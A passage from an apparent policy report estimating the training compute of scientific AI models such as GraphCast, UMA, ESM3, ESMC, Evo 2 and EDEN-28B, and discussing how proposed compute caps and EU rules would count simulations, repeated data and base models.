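GraphCast was as large as its developers could practically fit on their hardware, and they expected more compute and finer data to allow larger versions. ECMWF's forecasting program uses a grid with 6.25 times as many points, 3.7 times as many vertical levels, and time steps as short as one hour, compared with GraphCast's six. Matching all three would multiply GraphCast's data by about 140. If training compute rose in proportion, the total would be 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP on the direct count, or 9 × 10^23 on the conventional estimate, which is just under 10^24.

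Developers can also add simulated weather to the training data. *MAUSAM* (2025) reports that Aurora was trained on archived forecasts and climate simulations as well as ERA5. A climate program can simulate as many centuries as the budget allows, but the results may not match the real atmosphere, since any error in the program would reappear in the training data.

### Models of atoms and materials

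Chemists use density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the equations for electrons, to calculate how atoms interact. DFT is accurate enough for designing drugs, batteries and catalysts, but its computing time rises with the cube of the number of atoms, so a calculation with twice as many atoms takes about eight times as long.

Meta's UMA models learn to predict the results of DFT calculations, and were trained on 459 million of them. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) report in *UMA* that models of this kind can reduce the time for a calculation from hours to less than a second. A single UMA model covers molecules, crystals and catalysts.

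UMA is also a graph neural network, in which nearby atoms exchange information, so the usual formula of 6 operations per parameter greatly underestimates its computation. Using the settings of the medium UMA model, Wood and colleagues count about 9 operations per parameter for each connection between atoms. Each atom has up to 30 connections, which gives up to about 270 operations per parameter for each atom. They describe the gap as two to three orders of magnitude, but their figures give a factor of about 45 (270 divided by 6).

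The large model has 700 million parameters and processed 2.58 million batches of about 44,000 atoms in pre-training. If the figure of 270 holds for this model too, the calculation is:

270 × (7 × 10^8) × (1.14 × 10^11) = 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP

This fits the developers' own estimate of their training budget, on the order of 10^22 FLOP. The hardware method gives a higher figure of 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 128 H100s running for a total of 31 days at 30 per cent utilisation. The direct count implies that utilisation in pre-training was only about 8 per cent.

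Chip-hours can badly overstate training compute, as the medium model shows. It took 129,000 chip-hours, compared with 95,000 for the large model. At 16-bit speed and 30 per cent utilisation, 129,000 chip-hours would be 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. But two-thirds of those hours went to fine-tuning in 32-bit arithmetic, which an H200 performs up to 15 times more slowly. The model also uses only about 50 million of its 1.4 billion parameters for any one structure. By the direct count, pre-training took 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and fine-tuning probably added no more than a few times that.

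| Model | Chips and time | From hardware, at 30% utilisation (FLOP) | From the design (FLOP) | Higher figure's factor below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4s, 28 days | 6.4 × 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1,600 |
| GenCast | 32 TPU v5s, 5 days | 1.9 × 10^21 (faster chip) | – | 5,300 |
| Aurora | 32 A100s, 17.5 days | 4.5 × 10^21 | 9.4 × 10^21 | 1,100 |
| UMA, large | 128 H100s, 31 days | 1.0 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^22 (pre-training) | 100 |

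The table omits two other well-known models: Google DeepMind's GNoME, which predicts which crystals will be stable, and Microsoft's MatterGen, which proposes new materials with chosen properties. Estimating either model's training compute would require its chip-hours or a count of operations like UMA's. The number of parameters would not be enough, since the usual formula gives a figure 45 times too low for UMA. Reaching 10^25 FLOP on A100s at 30 per cent utilisation would take about 30 million chip-hours.

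### The computation behind the training data

All of these totals leave out the simulations that produced the training data. UMA's largest source of molecules was an early version of Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), which Meta built with universities and national laboratories. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 140 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. These are usually said to have taken six billion processor-hours (hours on one processor core), although the paper's summary gives only "billions". Six billion would be about 43 hours per calculation, which is plausible for a computationally demanding form of DFT.

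Converting this to FLOP requires an assumption about speed. A typical server core can perform 16 operations per clock cycle in 64-bit arithmetic, and 2.5 billion cycles per second, for a peak of 4 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If the software achieved a quarter of that:

(6 × 10^9) hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^10 FLOP/s = 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is ten times the direct count for training the large UMA model. The result could be wrong by a factor of five or more in either direction. At 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per core, the total would be 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Newer cores can perform 32 operations per cycle, and if all of them had run at full speed, the total would be 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

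UMA used only 76 million of these calculations, which would account for about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. It also used 383 million calculations from four other datasets. If those took as much computation on average, the simulations behind UMA would total about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, because most of the other datasets used forms of DFT that require less computation.

The difference in cost is also larger than the difference in FLOP. Generating the OMol25 dataset would cost $60 million at an assumed one cent per core-hour, while training the large UMA model would cost about $190,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

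### Whether a limit would count it

The Commission's guidelines come closest to counting simulations, because they include the computation used to generate synthetic data. The rule is aimed at developers who train one AI model on the output of another, and it is unclear whether it also covers the results of a physics program. OMol25 would probably be exempt as public data because Meta has released it, even though Meta would almost certainly recognise data it made itself. UMA cannot generate language, so it would fall outside the rules for general-purpose models anyway.

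The 2023 executive order covered models "trained using" more than a set amount of computing power, which most naturally means the power used in the training run, not in the simulations that produced the training data. Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training would also exclude those simulations.

Including simulations would make the most difference under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The large UMA model is nearly 50 times below that cap on the direct count. If the simulations for all five datasets took as much compute on average as those for OMol25, including them would bring the total to about 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The uncertainty in the conversion is easily large enough to put the total over the cap. The estimated total would still be more than ten times below 10^25 FLOP.

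It would also be hard to decide how much of a dataset's computing to count toward each model, because many teams train on the same public data. *Zatom-2* (2026) describes a model that uses subsets of about four million calculations from OMol25 and one million from a similar collection for materials. If every user had to count the whole of OMol25, a student training a tiny model on a single chip would start at 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting only the share used would be fairer, and would add only about 6 × 10^21 FLOP for Zatom-2's four million calculations, but it would require records of how much computing each calculation took. The question is even harder for ERA5, which ECMWF made for climate research in general and would have needed without any AI.

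Counting simulations toward the limit would also extend it to ordinary scientific computing. Chemists could legally run the same six billion hours of DFT as long as nobody trained a large enough model on the results. To enforce the rule, inspectors would have to trace the history of datasets made on conventional processors, which would be much harder than monitoring clusters of AI chips.

The argument for counting data generation is that developers could otherwise get around a cap on training by moving computation into generating data. A company could run a very large language model to write and filter training examples, then train a smaller model on them. Physical simulation is much less useful for this, because the data a DFT program produces, such as the energies of molecules, can't be used to train a model to write software. The simplest rule would count the computation used to generate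 data with AI models and exempt the computation used by programs that solve physical equations.

Even that distinction would need careful drafting. Levine and colleagues used machine-learning models to move some of the atoms into new arrangements before calculating their energies with DFT. A sensible rule would count the machine-learning step and exempt the DFT calculations, which almost certainly took most of the six billion hours.

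## ESM3 and protein language models

AlphaFold and similar structure predictors learn from a few hundred thousand measured protein structures. Protein language models can learn from amino-acid sequences alone, and biologists have collected billions of those, so developers can use much more computation to train them. The largest known example is ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports a training total of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 26 times the estimate for AlphaFold 3 and just above the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

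### Learning by filling in blanks

During training, the developers' software hides some of the amino acids in a sequence, and the model gives a probability for each possible amino acid at every hidden position. The training error, or loss, depends on the probability it gave to the right answer:

loss = average over hidden positions of −log p(true amino acid, given the visible ones)

A model that guesses blindly among the 20 standard amino acids gives each a probability of 5 per cent and has a loss of 3.0, using natural logarithms. One that gives the correct amino acid a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.7.

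EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* compares this to filling in missing words in a sentence. The exercise teaches the model some biology because evolution mostly keeps mutations that leave a protein working. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together, a pattern AlphaFold 2 also uses when it compares related proteins. Learning these pairings helps a model fill in the blanks more accurately, so its parameters store information about protein shapes even if it never trains on a structure. AlphaFold 2 can look up this evidence each time it runs, but a language model has to store it, which helps explain why the largest have billions of parameters.

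Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimates that public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences, although many are near-copies of one another.

Most protein language models are also easier to train with more computation because they are standard transformers. They don't have AlphaFold's grid of residue pairs, which caused memory problems, and chips spend a larger share of their time on matrix multiplication. The usual formula for estimating training compute works well for them if the token count is right.

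### ESM2 and xTrimoPGLM-100B

Meta's ESM2 models, from 2022, range from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. The supplement to the journal version of the ESM3 paper, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes and Rives, 2025), gives 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP for training the 3-billion-parameter version. By the formula, that implies about a trillion training tokens. According to *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*, ESM2 trained on only about 65 million distinct sequences. If these averaged 250 amino acids, Meta trained the model on the same data about 60 times.

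The training compute of the largest ESM2 model is less certain. NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design* reports that ESM3 used roughly 25 times as much compute as ESM2. If the comparison is with the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM2, this implies that version used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

In 2023, Tsinghua University and the biotech company BioMap Research used much more computing power to train xTrimoPGLM-100B. The model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI reports the same figure, which is six times the threshold that the 2023 executive order later set for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

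The hardware method gives a different estimate. The developers used 768 A100 chips between 18 January and 30 June 2023, a period of 163 days.

768 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 14,083,200 = 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP at peak speed

At 30 per cent utilisation, the total would be 1.0 × 10^24, which is at the proposed cap. The design figure is more reliable because it doesn't require guessing the utilisation, and it implies that the chips averaged 18 per cent of peak speed. The run lasted over five months and probably included interruptions. An inspector who knew only the chip count and the dates could not have determined whether this model's total was above or below 10^24.

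### ESM3's missing tokens

ESM3 learns from each protein's sequence, structure and function. A separate model converts the local shape around each amino acid into one of 4,096 structure tokens, and other software converts descriptions of the protein's function into tokens. During training, ESM3 fills in hidden parts of all three. It can then design a protein from a partial description, such as the positions of a few atoms and a keyword for what the protein should do.

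The largest version has 98 billion parameters, and Hayes and colleagues describe its training data as 771 billion unique tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula gives:

6 × (9.8 × 10^10) × (7.71 × 10^11) = 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP

This is less than half the reported total. Hayes and Rives state in the supplement that the model trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens, which explains the difference.

6 × (9.8 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^12) = 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP

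The two numbers differ because the developers used much of the data more than once, about 2.3 times on average. They grouped similar proteins into clusters. For each training example, the software picked a random cluster and then a random protein from it, which stopped large families of near-identical proteins from dominating the training data. If a cluster has n proteins and the software draws from it k times, the expected number of different proteins is n × (1 − (1 − 1/n)^k). Three draws from a cluster of 20 give about 2.9 different proteins, but three draws from a cluster of one always give the same one. Hayes and Rives used this formula to estimate the number of unique tokens from the number of repeats.

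A model can still learn from a protein it has already seen, because the software hides different amino acids each time. Each repeat takes as much computation as training on a new protein.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore allow ESM3 by the lower figure but prohibit it by the higher one. The higher figure is the right one for a limit on training compute because it counts the operations the chips performed. It also follows the European Commission's rule that repeated data counts every time. Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data and fine-tune the finished model could only raise the higher figure.

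ESM3 exceeds the cap by only 7 per cent, well within the 30 per cent error that the Commission allows in estimates. EvolutionaryScale could have met the cap by ending the run about 7 per cent earlier. This would probably have made little difference to the model, because Hayes and Rives found that its error in predicting sequences fell in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. The cap would constrain a larger successor much more.

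NVIDIA identifies the machine as the Andromeda cluster of H100 chips, but the total would be difficult to check from the hardware because the developers mixed 8-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, each with a different peak speed. At the 16-bit speed and 30 per cent utilisation, 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP would take about a million chip-hours and cost about $2 million at $2 an hour. That's more than ten times the cost of training the large UMA model, but a company or a large research institute could easily afford it.

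### What the extra compute achieved

EvolutionaryScale also trained smaller versions of ESM3, which give some idea of what scientists would lose under a lower cap. Training the 7-billion-parameter version on about 560 billion tokens took 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP by the formula, about 45 times less than training the largest version.

In a test with 46 tasks, Hayes and Rives gave each model the positions of a few amino acids that bind another molecule and had it design a whole protein around them. The original 7-billion-parameter and 98-billion-parameter versions solved 19 and 27 per cent of the tasks within 128 attempts. Fine-tuning each model on good and bad examples of its own designs raised the smaller version's score to 37 per cent and the larger one's to 66 per cent. RFdiffusion, a predecessor of the specialised design model RFdiffusion3, solved 48 per cent, so only the fine-tuned larger version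 beat it. These scores come from another model's predictions of how the designs would fold, not from laboratory tests.

The gain in structure prediction was smaller. On a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the 98-billion-parameter ESM3 scored 0.879 and the 7-billion-parameter version 0.848. ESMFold, which adds a folding module to the 3-billion-parameter ESM2, scored 0.861. The largest ESM3 used about 60 times as much training compute as that ESM2 model and scored slightly higher than ESMFold, though ESMFold had the advantage of being trained specifically for the task.

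ESM3's best-known result is a new green fluorescent protein, a type of protein that biologists use to make parts of cells glow. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* reports that it shares only 58 per cent of its sequence with the closest known protein but is about as bright as natural versions. The developers made 96 candidates in each of two rounds. They predicted the candidates' structures with the 7-billion-parameter version of ESM3, so even this result relied partly on a model trained with far less computing power than any proposed cap would allow.

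The smallest ESM3 model suggests that better data can replace some training compute. With 1.4 billion parameters and 6.72 × 10^20 FLOP, it matched the 3-billion-parameter ESM2 at predicting which amino acids touch, using 27 times less compute. Hayes and Rives attribute this to training on protein structures and functions as well as sequences. However, most of those structures were predicted by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, and the 27-fold difference excludes the compute used to predict them. Under the Commission's rules, that compute would be exempt because the predictions came from public databases.

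### ESMC and what its scaling shows

ESMC (ESM Cambrian), like ESM2, is trained on protein sequences alone. It is designed to produce representations, which are lists of numbers describing each amino acid. Other programs can use these representations to predict a protein's shape or function, whereas ESM3 is designed mainly to generate new proteins.

The largest ESMC model has only 6 billion parameters but was trained on 6.2 trillion tokens. EvolutionaryScale reports that training used 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP, about 22 per cent of ESM3's total. The formula gives 2.2 × 10^23, about 6 per cent less. That difference is roughly what would be expected because the formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens.

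| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | From the formula (FLOP) | Published (FLOP) | Published total compared with 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2 3B | 3 billion | about 1 trillion (implied) | – | 1.8 × 10^22 | 56 times below |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^23 | about 6 × 10^23 | 1.7 times below |
| ESM3, smallest | 1.4 billion | 75 billion | 6.3 × 10^20 | 6.72 × 10^20 | 1,500 times below |
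| ESM3, largest | 98 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.06 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^24 | 7 per cent above |
| ESMC 6B | 6 billion | 6.2 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 | 2.37 × 10^23 | 4.2 times below |

Profluent's ProGen3, another large protein language model, is not in the table. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so a reliable estimate of its training compute would need the number of parameters it uses for each amino acid as well as its total parameter count.

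Counting only unique tokens would underestimate ESMC's training compute by even more than ESM3's. ESMC's 2.8 billion sequences contain roughly 700 billion amino acids if they are about as long as ESM3's, so the developers went through them about nine times. Using only the unique tokens would give 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, a revised copy of the original announcement, lists 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP for all three sizes of ESMC, but that is the total for the smallest. Biohub's *ESMC 600M* gives the correct figure for each size.

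Biohub, a non-profit research organisation that now employs members of the EvolutionaryScale team, released ESMC's largest version openly in May 2026. Sal Candido, the ESMC preprint's lead author, says in Benchling's *Behind the Model* that the team built it about a year and a half earlier. Its modest training compute is therefore poor evidence of how much a protein language model started in 2026 would use.

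The developers measured ESMC's progress by how well it predicted which pairs of amino acids in a protein touch. For a protein of length L, they took the L pairs the model was most confident about and counted how many were correct. According to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, a summary of the preprint, each tenfold increase in training compute raised this score by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off up to 6 billion parameters.

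ESM2 had shown diminishing returns from added parameters, possibly because it was trained on a small dataset about 60 times over. The main change from ESM2 was the addition of sequences from soil, seawater and animal guts, which increased the number of training sequences 56-fold. If repeated data did limit ESM2, new sequences make larger training runs more worthwhile. DNA sequencing supplies new sequences much faster than laboratories can measure protein structures.

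EvolutionaryScale reports that the 600-million-parameter ESMC rivals the 3-billion-parameter ESM2. ESMC needs much less compute to run, but its training took slightly more, 2.17 × 10^22 FLOP compared with 1.8 × 10^22 for ESM2. The developers deliberately trained the smaller model for longer than would have been most efficient. A cap on training compute discourages this approach, which uses more compute in training so that every laboratory using the model needs less to run it.

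The results also don't show that ESMC can replace ESM3 at under a quarter of the compute. Predicting contacts tests what a model has learned about structure, not whether it can design a protein to specification. Even the published contact scores aren't comparable, because the developers fine-tuned ESM3 for the test but fitted only a simple statistical model to ESMC's output, and they used different sets of proteins. The results also don't establish what would happen beyond 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP, though the trend has to flatten eventually because no model can get more than 100 per cent of contacts right.

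### ESMFold2 and the compute it inherits

ESMFold2 turns ESMC's representations into three-dimensional structures. According to Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, the developers kept the language model's parameters fixed while training the folding module. Like AlphaFold 3, the module uses diffusion, and it can handle DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins.

Users can give ESMFold2 a single sequence or add an alignment, the set of related sequences that AlphaFold relies on. Using a single sequence avoids searching a database for related ones and makes the model about ten times faster, according to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*. An alignment improves accuracy on difficult proteins.

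Biohub's *ESMFold2* reports that the model equals or beats AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins fit together and how antibodies attach to their targets, two categories in the FoldBench test set. URIBurner's *A World Model of Protein Biology*, an automated summary of the release, gives success rates of 71 per cent for pairs of proteins from single sequences, 77 per cent for pairs with alignments, and 55 per cent for antibodies. These percentages are unconfirmed, and measuring any lead over AlphaFold 3 would require that model's scores under the same conditions. The results also depend on the number of attempts, because Biohub notes that extra computation when running ESMFold2 can greatly improve them, especially on antibodies.

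The model has also done well in laboratory tests. Biohub (2026) used it to design proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. Depending on the target, 36 to 88 per cent of the small designs worked, as did 15 to 29 per cent of those based on antibodies.

Under the Commission's method, ESMFold2's total should include all 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP used to train ESMC, even though ESMC's parameters stayed unchanged during the folding stage. It should also include the compute used to train the folding module, but Biohub's descriptions of the model don't give that figure. If it was the same as the estimate for AlphaFold 3, 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP, the total would be about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

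Running the frozen language model during this training adds very little compute, because it needs only a forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter for each amino acid. Even 100 million examples of 500 amino acids each would add 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

About 85 per cent of the estimated total therefore comes from the language model. If a developer reported only the folding module, ESMFold2's training compute would look similar to AlphaFold's, when the full total is about seven times higher. That total is still 3.6 times below a cap of 10^24. The largest ESM3 exceeds that cap by itself, so any folding module trained on top of it would also exceed the cap if the language model's training were counted.

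## Evo 2 and genomic language models

Genomic language models learn from DNA, which contains both the instructions for making proteins and the sequences that control when cells make them. DNA data is so plentiful that developers have trained these models with more computation than ESM3 used. Evo 2 appears to have used the most. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released it in February 2025 with NVIDIA and several universities. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues estimate in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that training took 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice ESM3's total.

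### Predicting the next letter

Evo 2 predicts the next letter (A, C, G or T) in a stretch of DNA. Researchers score such models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters a model is still choosing between. Random guessing scores 4 and perfect prediction scores 1. DNA is hard to predict, and in *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, Ku, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report a perplexity of 2.83 for the best of several 7-billion-parameter models after training on 400 billion letters.

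Predictions this uncertain are still useful. Evolution removes many harmful mutations, so a mutation that makes a sequence much less probable according to the model is more likely to be harmful. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 rivalled leading protein language models of a similar kind at predicting the effects of mutations in proteins. Unlike protein models, it can also score mutations outside genes.

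The model can also generate DNA. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that scientists used a fine-tuned version of the model to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses.

The training dataset contains 8.84 trillion letters. Animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus account for 6.98 trillion of them. Another 854 billion come from metagenomes, which are mixtures of DNA that biologists collect from places such as seawater and animal guts. Brixi and colleagues left out viruses that infect humans, animals or plants, as a safety measure.

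Much of the DNA in larger organisms is repetitive, so the developers gave errors in repetitive stretches a tenth of the normal weight. This changes what the model learns but not the training compute, because the chips perform the same calculations for every letter.

### The published figure

Brixi and colleagues' estimate comes from the standard formula:

6 × (4.03 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) = 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

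The 9.3 trillion figure is the number of letters the model processed, about 5 per cent more than the dataset contains. Confusing unique and repeated tokens, which affected ESM3's total, would therefore make little difference here.

The preprint lists 6.6 trillion letters for the first stage of pre-training and 1.1 trillion for the second, but 8.7 trillion for the two together. One of the stage figures is probably a misprint, because multiplying the 516,000 updates by 16.8 million letters each also gives 8.7 trillion. A later phase added 600 billion letters, bringing the total to 9.3 trillion. If both stage figures were right, the training compute would be 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

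Brixi and colleagues also list estimates for well-known language models:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.26 × 10^22 | 790 times below |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13 billion | 5.6 trillion | 4.37 × 10^23 | 23 times below |
| Evo 2 40B | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 | 4.4 times below |
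| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.28 × 10^24 | 3.0 times below |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.78 × 10^24 | 2.6 times below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.64 × 10^25 | 3.6 times above |

Evo 2 used about five times as much compute as OLMo 2, an open language model from a non-profit institute, and a sixteenth as much as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek V3, a general-purpose Chinese model, used only 1.5 times as much as Evo 2, so a cap with no exemptions could allow Evo 2 and stop DeepSeek V3 only if it were set in the narrow range between them.

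Evo 2 used nearly 180 times as much compute as its predecessor, Evo 1. It has about six times as many parameters, but most of the increase came from training on 31 times as many letters of DNA. Evo 1 was trained only on the short genomes of bacteria, similar single-celled organisms and the viruses that infect them. An intermediate model, Evo 1.5, extended Evo 1's pre-training by only 50 per cent, according to *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*.

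The hardware method gives a higher figure for Evo 1. *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* reports two weeks of training on 64 chips and two more weeks on 128. At 30 per cent utilisation, that comes to 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP if all the chips were A100s, or 6.9 × 10^22 if they were all H100s. Evo 2's total is more than 30 times the higher figure.

NVIDIA says Evo 2 was trained on 2,048 H100s. At 30 per cent utilisation, these chips would have taken about 43 days to reach 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, that would have cost roughly $4 million.

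### What a million-letter context adds

Brixi and colleagues caution that their estimate ignores mixed precision and context length. Mixed precision, the use of both 8-bit and longer numbers, doesn't change the total if every operation is counted equally, as it is under the European Commission's method.

The total computation depends on context length, the number of letters a model takes in at once. The formula misses this because it omits attention, the step in which the model compares letters with one another. Ku and colleagues warn that most approximations of this kind become inaccurate at very long contexts.

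Evo 2 can take in a million letters of DNA at once, but its developers used contexts that long only near the end of training. In pre-training, the model took in 1,024 letters at a time and later 8,192. In the final phase, the developers trained it on 200 billion letters at each of three context lengths: about 131,000, 262,000 and one million.

Evo 2's design also avoids most of the comparisons, because most of its layers use convolutions, which combine nearby letters through a sliding filter. Some filters cover 7 letters, others cover 128, and the longest span the whole sequence. A 128-letter filter takes about 2 million operations per letter in each layer, compared with about 80 billion per letter for one forward pass through all the parameters. The longest filters take more, but the compute they need grows far more slowly with context length than the compute attention needs.

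That leaves the few layers that do use attention. Ku and colleagues put five in the 7-billion-parameter version, which has 32 layers. In the same proportion, the largest version would have about eight in its 50 layers. The missing work for each letter is then:

6 × attention layers × context length × model width

At the full context length, the work the formula leaves out is 6 × 8 × 1,048,576 × 8,192, or 4.1 × 10^11 operations per letter, which is 1.7 times the work it counts. But Evo 2 processed only about 2 per cent of its training letters at that length. Across all stages, the missing work comes to about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which raises Evo 2's total by about 5 per cent, to 2.37 × 10^24 FLOP.

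If Evo 2's developers had used attention in all 50 layers and a million-letter context throughout training, the total would have been about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. They had good reason not to, since starting with short contexts is more efficient and tends to produce a better model. A model can handle long contexts without a large training run. *Transformer models in genomics* describes HyenaDNA, an earlier and much smaller model that also handles up to a million letters.

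### The smaller versions

Arc also released a version of Evo 2 with 6.5 billion parameters, usually called the 7B, trained on 2.4 trillion letters. The formula gives 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP, 24 times less than for the 40B. The larger model was better at predicting how quickly human cells break down RNA and responded more strongly to deletions in some small RNAs that help regulate genes.

The 7B model may nevertheless have produced Evo 2's best-known laboratory result. The *Evo 2* code repository lists a 7B version fine-tuned on the family of viruses that includes ΦX174, the bacteriophage the scientists based their designs on. If they used that version, a cap of 10^23 FLOP would have allowed the work.

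The repository also lists a newer model, Evo 2 20B, and describes it as matching the 40B at double the speed. The speed is what one would expect from halving the number of parameters. The claim about performance comes from the developers, and the repository does not explain how they made the model. Its training compute depends heavily on the method:

- If they trained it from scratch on 9.3 trillion letters, the total would be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.
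- If they removed parts of the 40B and trained what remained, the Commission's method would include the 40B's training, for a total above 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP.
- If they used the 40B as a "parent" to teach a new model, the parent's training might not count, and the total could be well below 10^24 FLOP.

The same finished model could therefore comply with a cap of 10^24 FLOP or exceed it, depending on how its developers made it and which earlier work the rules count.

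### EDEN-28B

The nearest rival to Evo 2 is EDEN-28B, which the British company Basecamp Research announced in January 2026. Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues (2026), in *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models*, report that it has 28 billion parameters and trained on 9.7 trillion letters of DNA. They give its training compute as 1.95 × 10^24 FLOP, on 1,008 of NVIDIA's H200 chips. The formula gives a lower figure:

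6 × (2.8 × 10^10) × (9.7 × 10^12) = 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP

The training settings explain nearly all of the gap. The developers ran 640,920 updates, each on 2,016 sequences of 8,192 letters, which makes 10.6 trillion letters. Basecamp Research (2026) also mentions "over 10 trillion tokens" in its announcement. The software cut long sequences into windows that overlapped by 200 letters, so the model processed about 2.5 per cent of the letters twice. Most of the remaining difference is probably padding, the blank positions that fill a window when a piece of DNA is too short. The chips process these too. With 10.6 trillion letters, the formula gives 1.78 × 10^24 FLOP.

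EDEN-28B is also a standard transformer, with attention in all 48 layers. At a context of 8,192 letters, the attention comparisons that the formula omits add about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This brings the total to 1.93 × 10^24 FLOP, within about 1 per cent of the published figure. Munsamy and colleagues don't show how they calculated that figure, but they may have multiplied the measured speed of the chips by the training time, as they did for the smaller EDEN models.

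Evo 2 used about 20 per cent more compute than EDEN-28B when both are counted the same way, including attention. It would still have used more if the lower count of its training letters were correct.

Basecamp wants to use EDEN to design medicines. Munsamy and colleagues fine-tuned it to design recombinases, enzymes that can insert a long piece of DNA at a chosen place in the genome. Given only 30 letters of DNA from the target site, the model produced working enzymes for all ten disease-related genes they tried, although the preprint gives the overall success rate as 63.2 per cent in one place and 53.6 per cent in another. Of the 33 small proteins the model designed to kill bacteria, 32 worked in laboratory tests. Many of the researchers work for Basecamp, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

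A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped EDEN-28B's training run about halfway, after roughly five trillion letters. The developers had the model generate recombinases at regular intervals, and a structure predictor rated a growing share of them as likely to fold properly until the end of training. The second half of the run therefore seems to have helped. Comparing the halfway model with the final one probably exaggerates the effect of a cap, because developers gradually reduce the size of the updates over a run. A model meant to finish at five trillion letters would have been better than EDEN-28B was at that point. The trend Munsamy and colleagues fitted to their smaller models implies that the cap would have raised perplexity by only about 4 per cent, but small differences in perplexity can matter more for difficult design tasks.

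The two teams reached different conclusions about which design makes the best use of compute. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2's mixture of convolutions and attention learned DNA more efficiently than a transformer. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, which describes the methods behind EDEN, reports that transformers improved more with size than models based on long convolutions. These results don't necessarily conflict, because EDEN learned only from metagenomes, while most of Evo 2's data came from animals, plants and other complex organisms, and Evo 2 combines three lengths of convolution with attention. If transformers are better for DNA, longer contexts will require many more FLOP.

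### How firm the record is

The available evidence suggests that Evo 2 still holds the training compute record among models built for science, but it isn't conclusive. Basecamp had an incentive to claim first place when it announced EDEN-28B, but it described the model only as "among the most computationally intensive biological models ever reported". A July 2026 copy of NVIDIA's page *Evo2* still calls Evo 2 the largest AI model for biology, though companies don't always update such pages. A drug company could also have trained a larger model without publishing anything.

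The estimate for Evo 2 is more reliable than most because the developers published the model's size, training settings and code. The plausible range is from about 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, using the lower letter count, to about 2.4 × 10^24, including attention. The whole range is at least twice a cap of 10^24. The published figure would have to be 4.4 times as high to reach 10^25 FLOP and 44 times as high to reach 10^26.

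## Scientific models built on top of general language models

ESMFold2 inherits about 85 per cent of its estimated training compute from the protein language model underneath it. Scientific models that start from a general-purpose language model can inherit more than 99 per cent. Such a model has two possible totals, which can fall on opposite sides of a cap:

added compute = FLOP used for the scientific training alone

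cumulative compute = added compute + FLOP used to train the base model

If the base model itself grew out of an earlier model, the cumulative count includes that model's training too.

Starting from an existing model is common in biology. Of the 1,196 biology models released since September 2024 that Epoch AI catalogued, 253, or about one in five, were fine-tuned from another model. The most common base was ESM2, used for 58 models. Even the largest ESM2 took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, so including that compute doesn't bring a fine-tuned model close to 10^24 FLOP. Whether to include the base model's compute matters much more when the base is a large language model.

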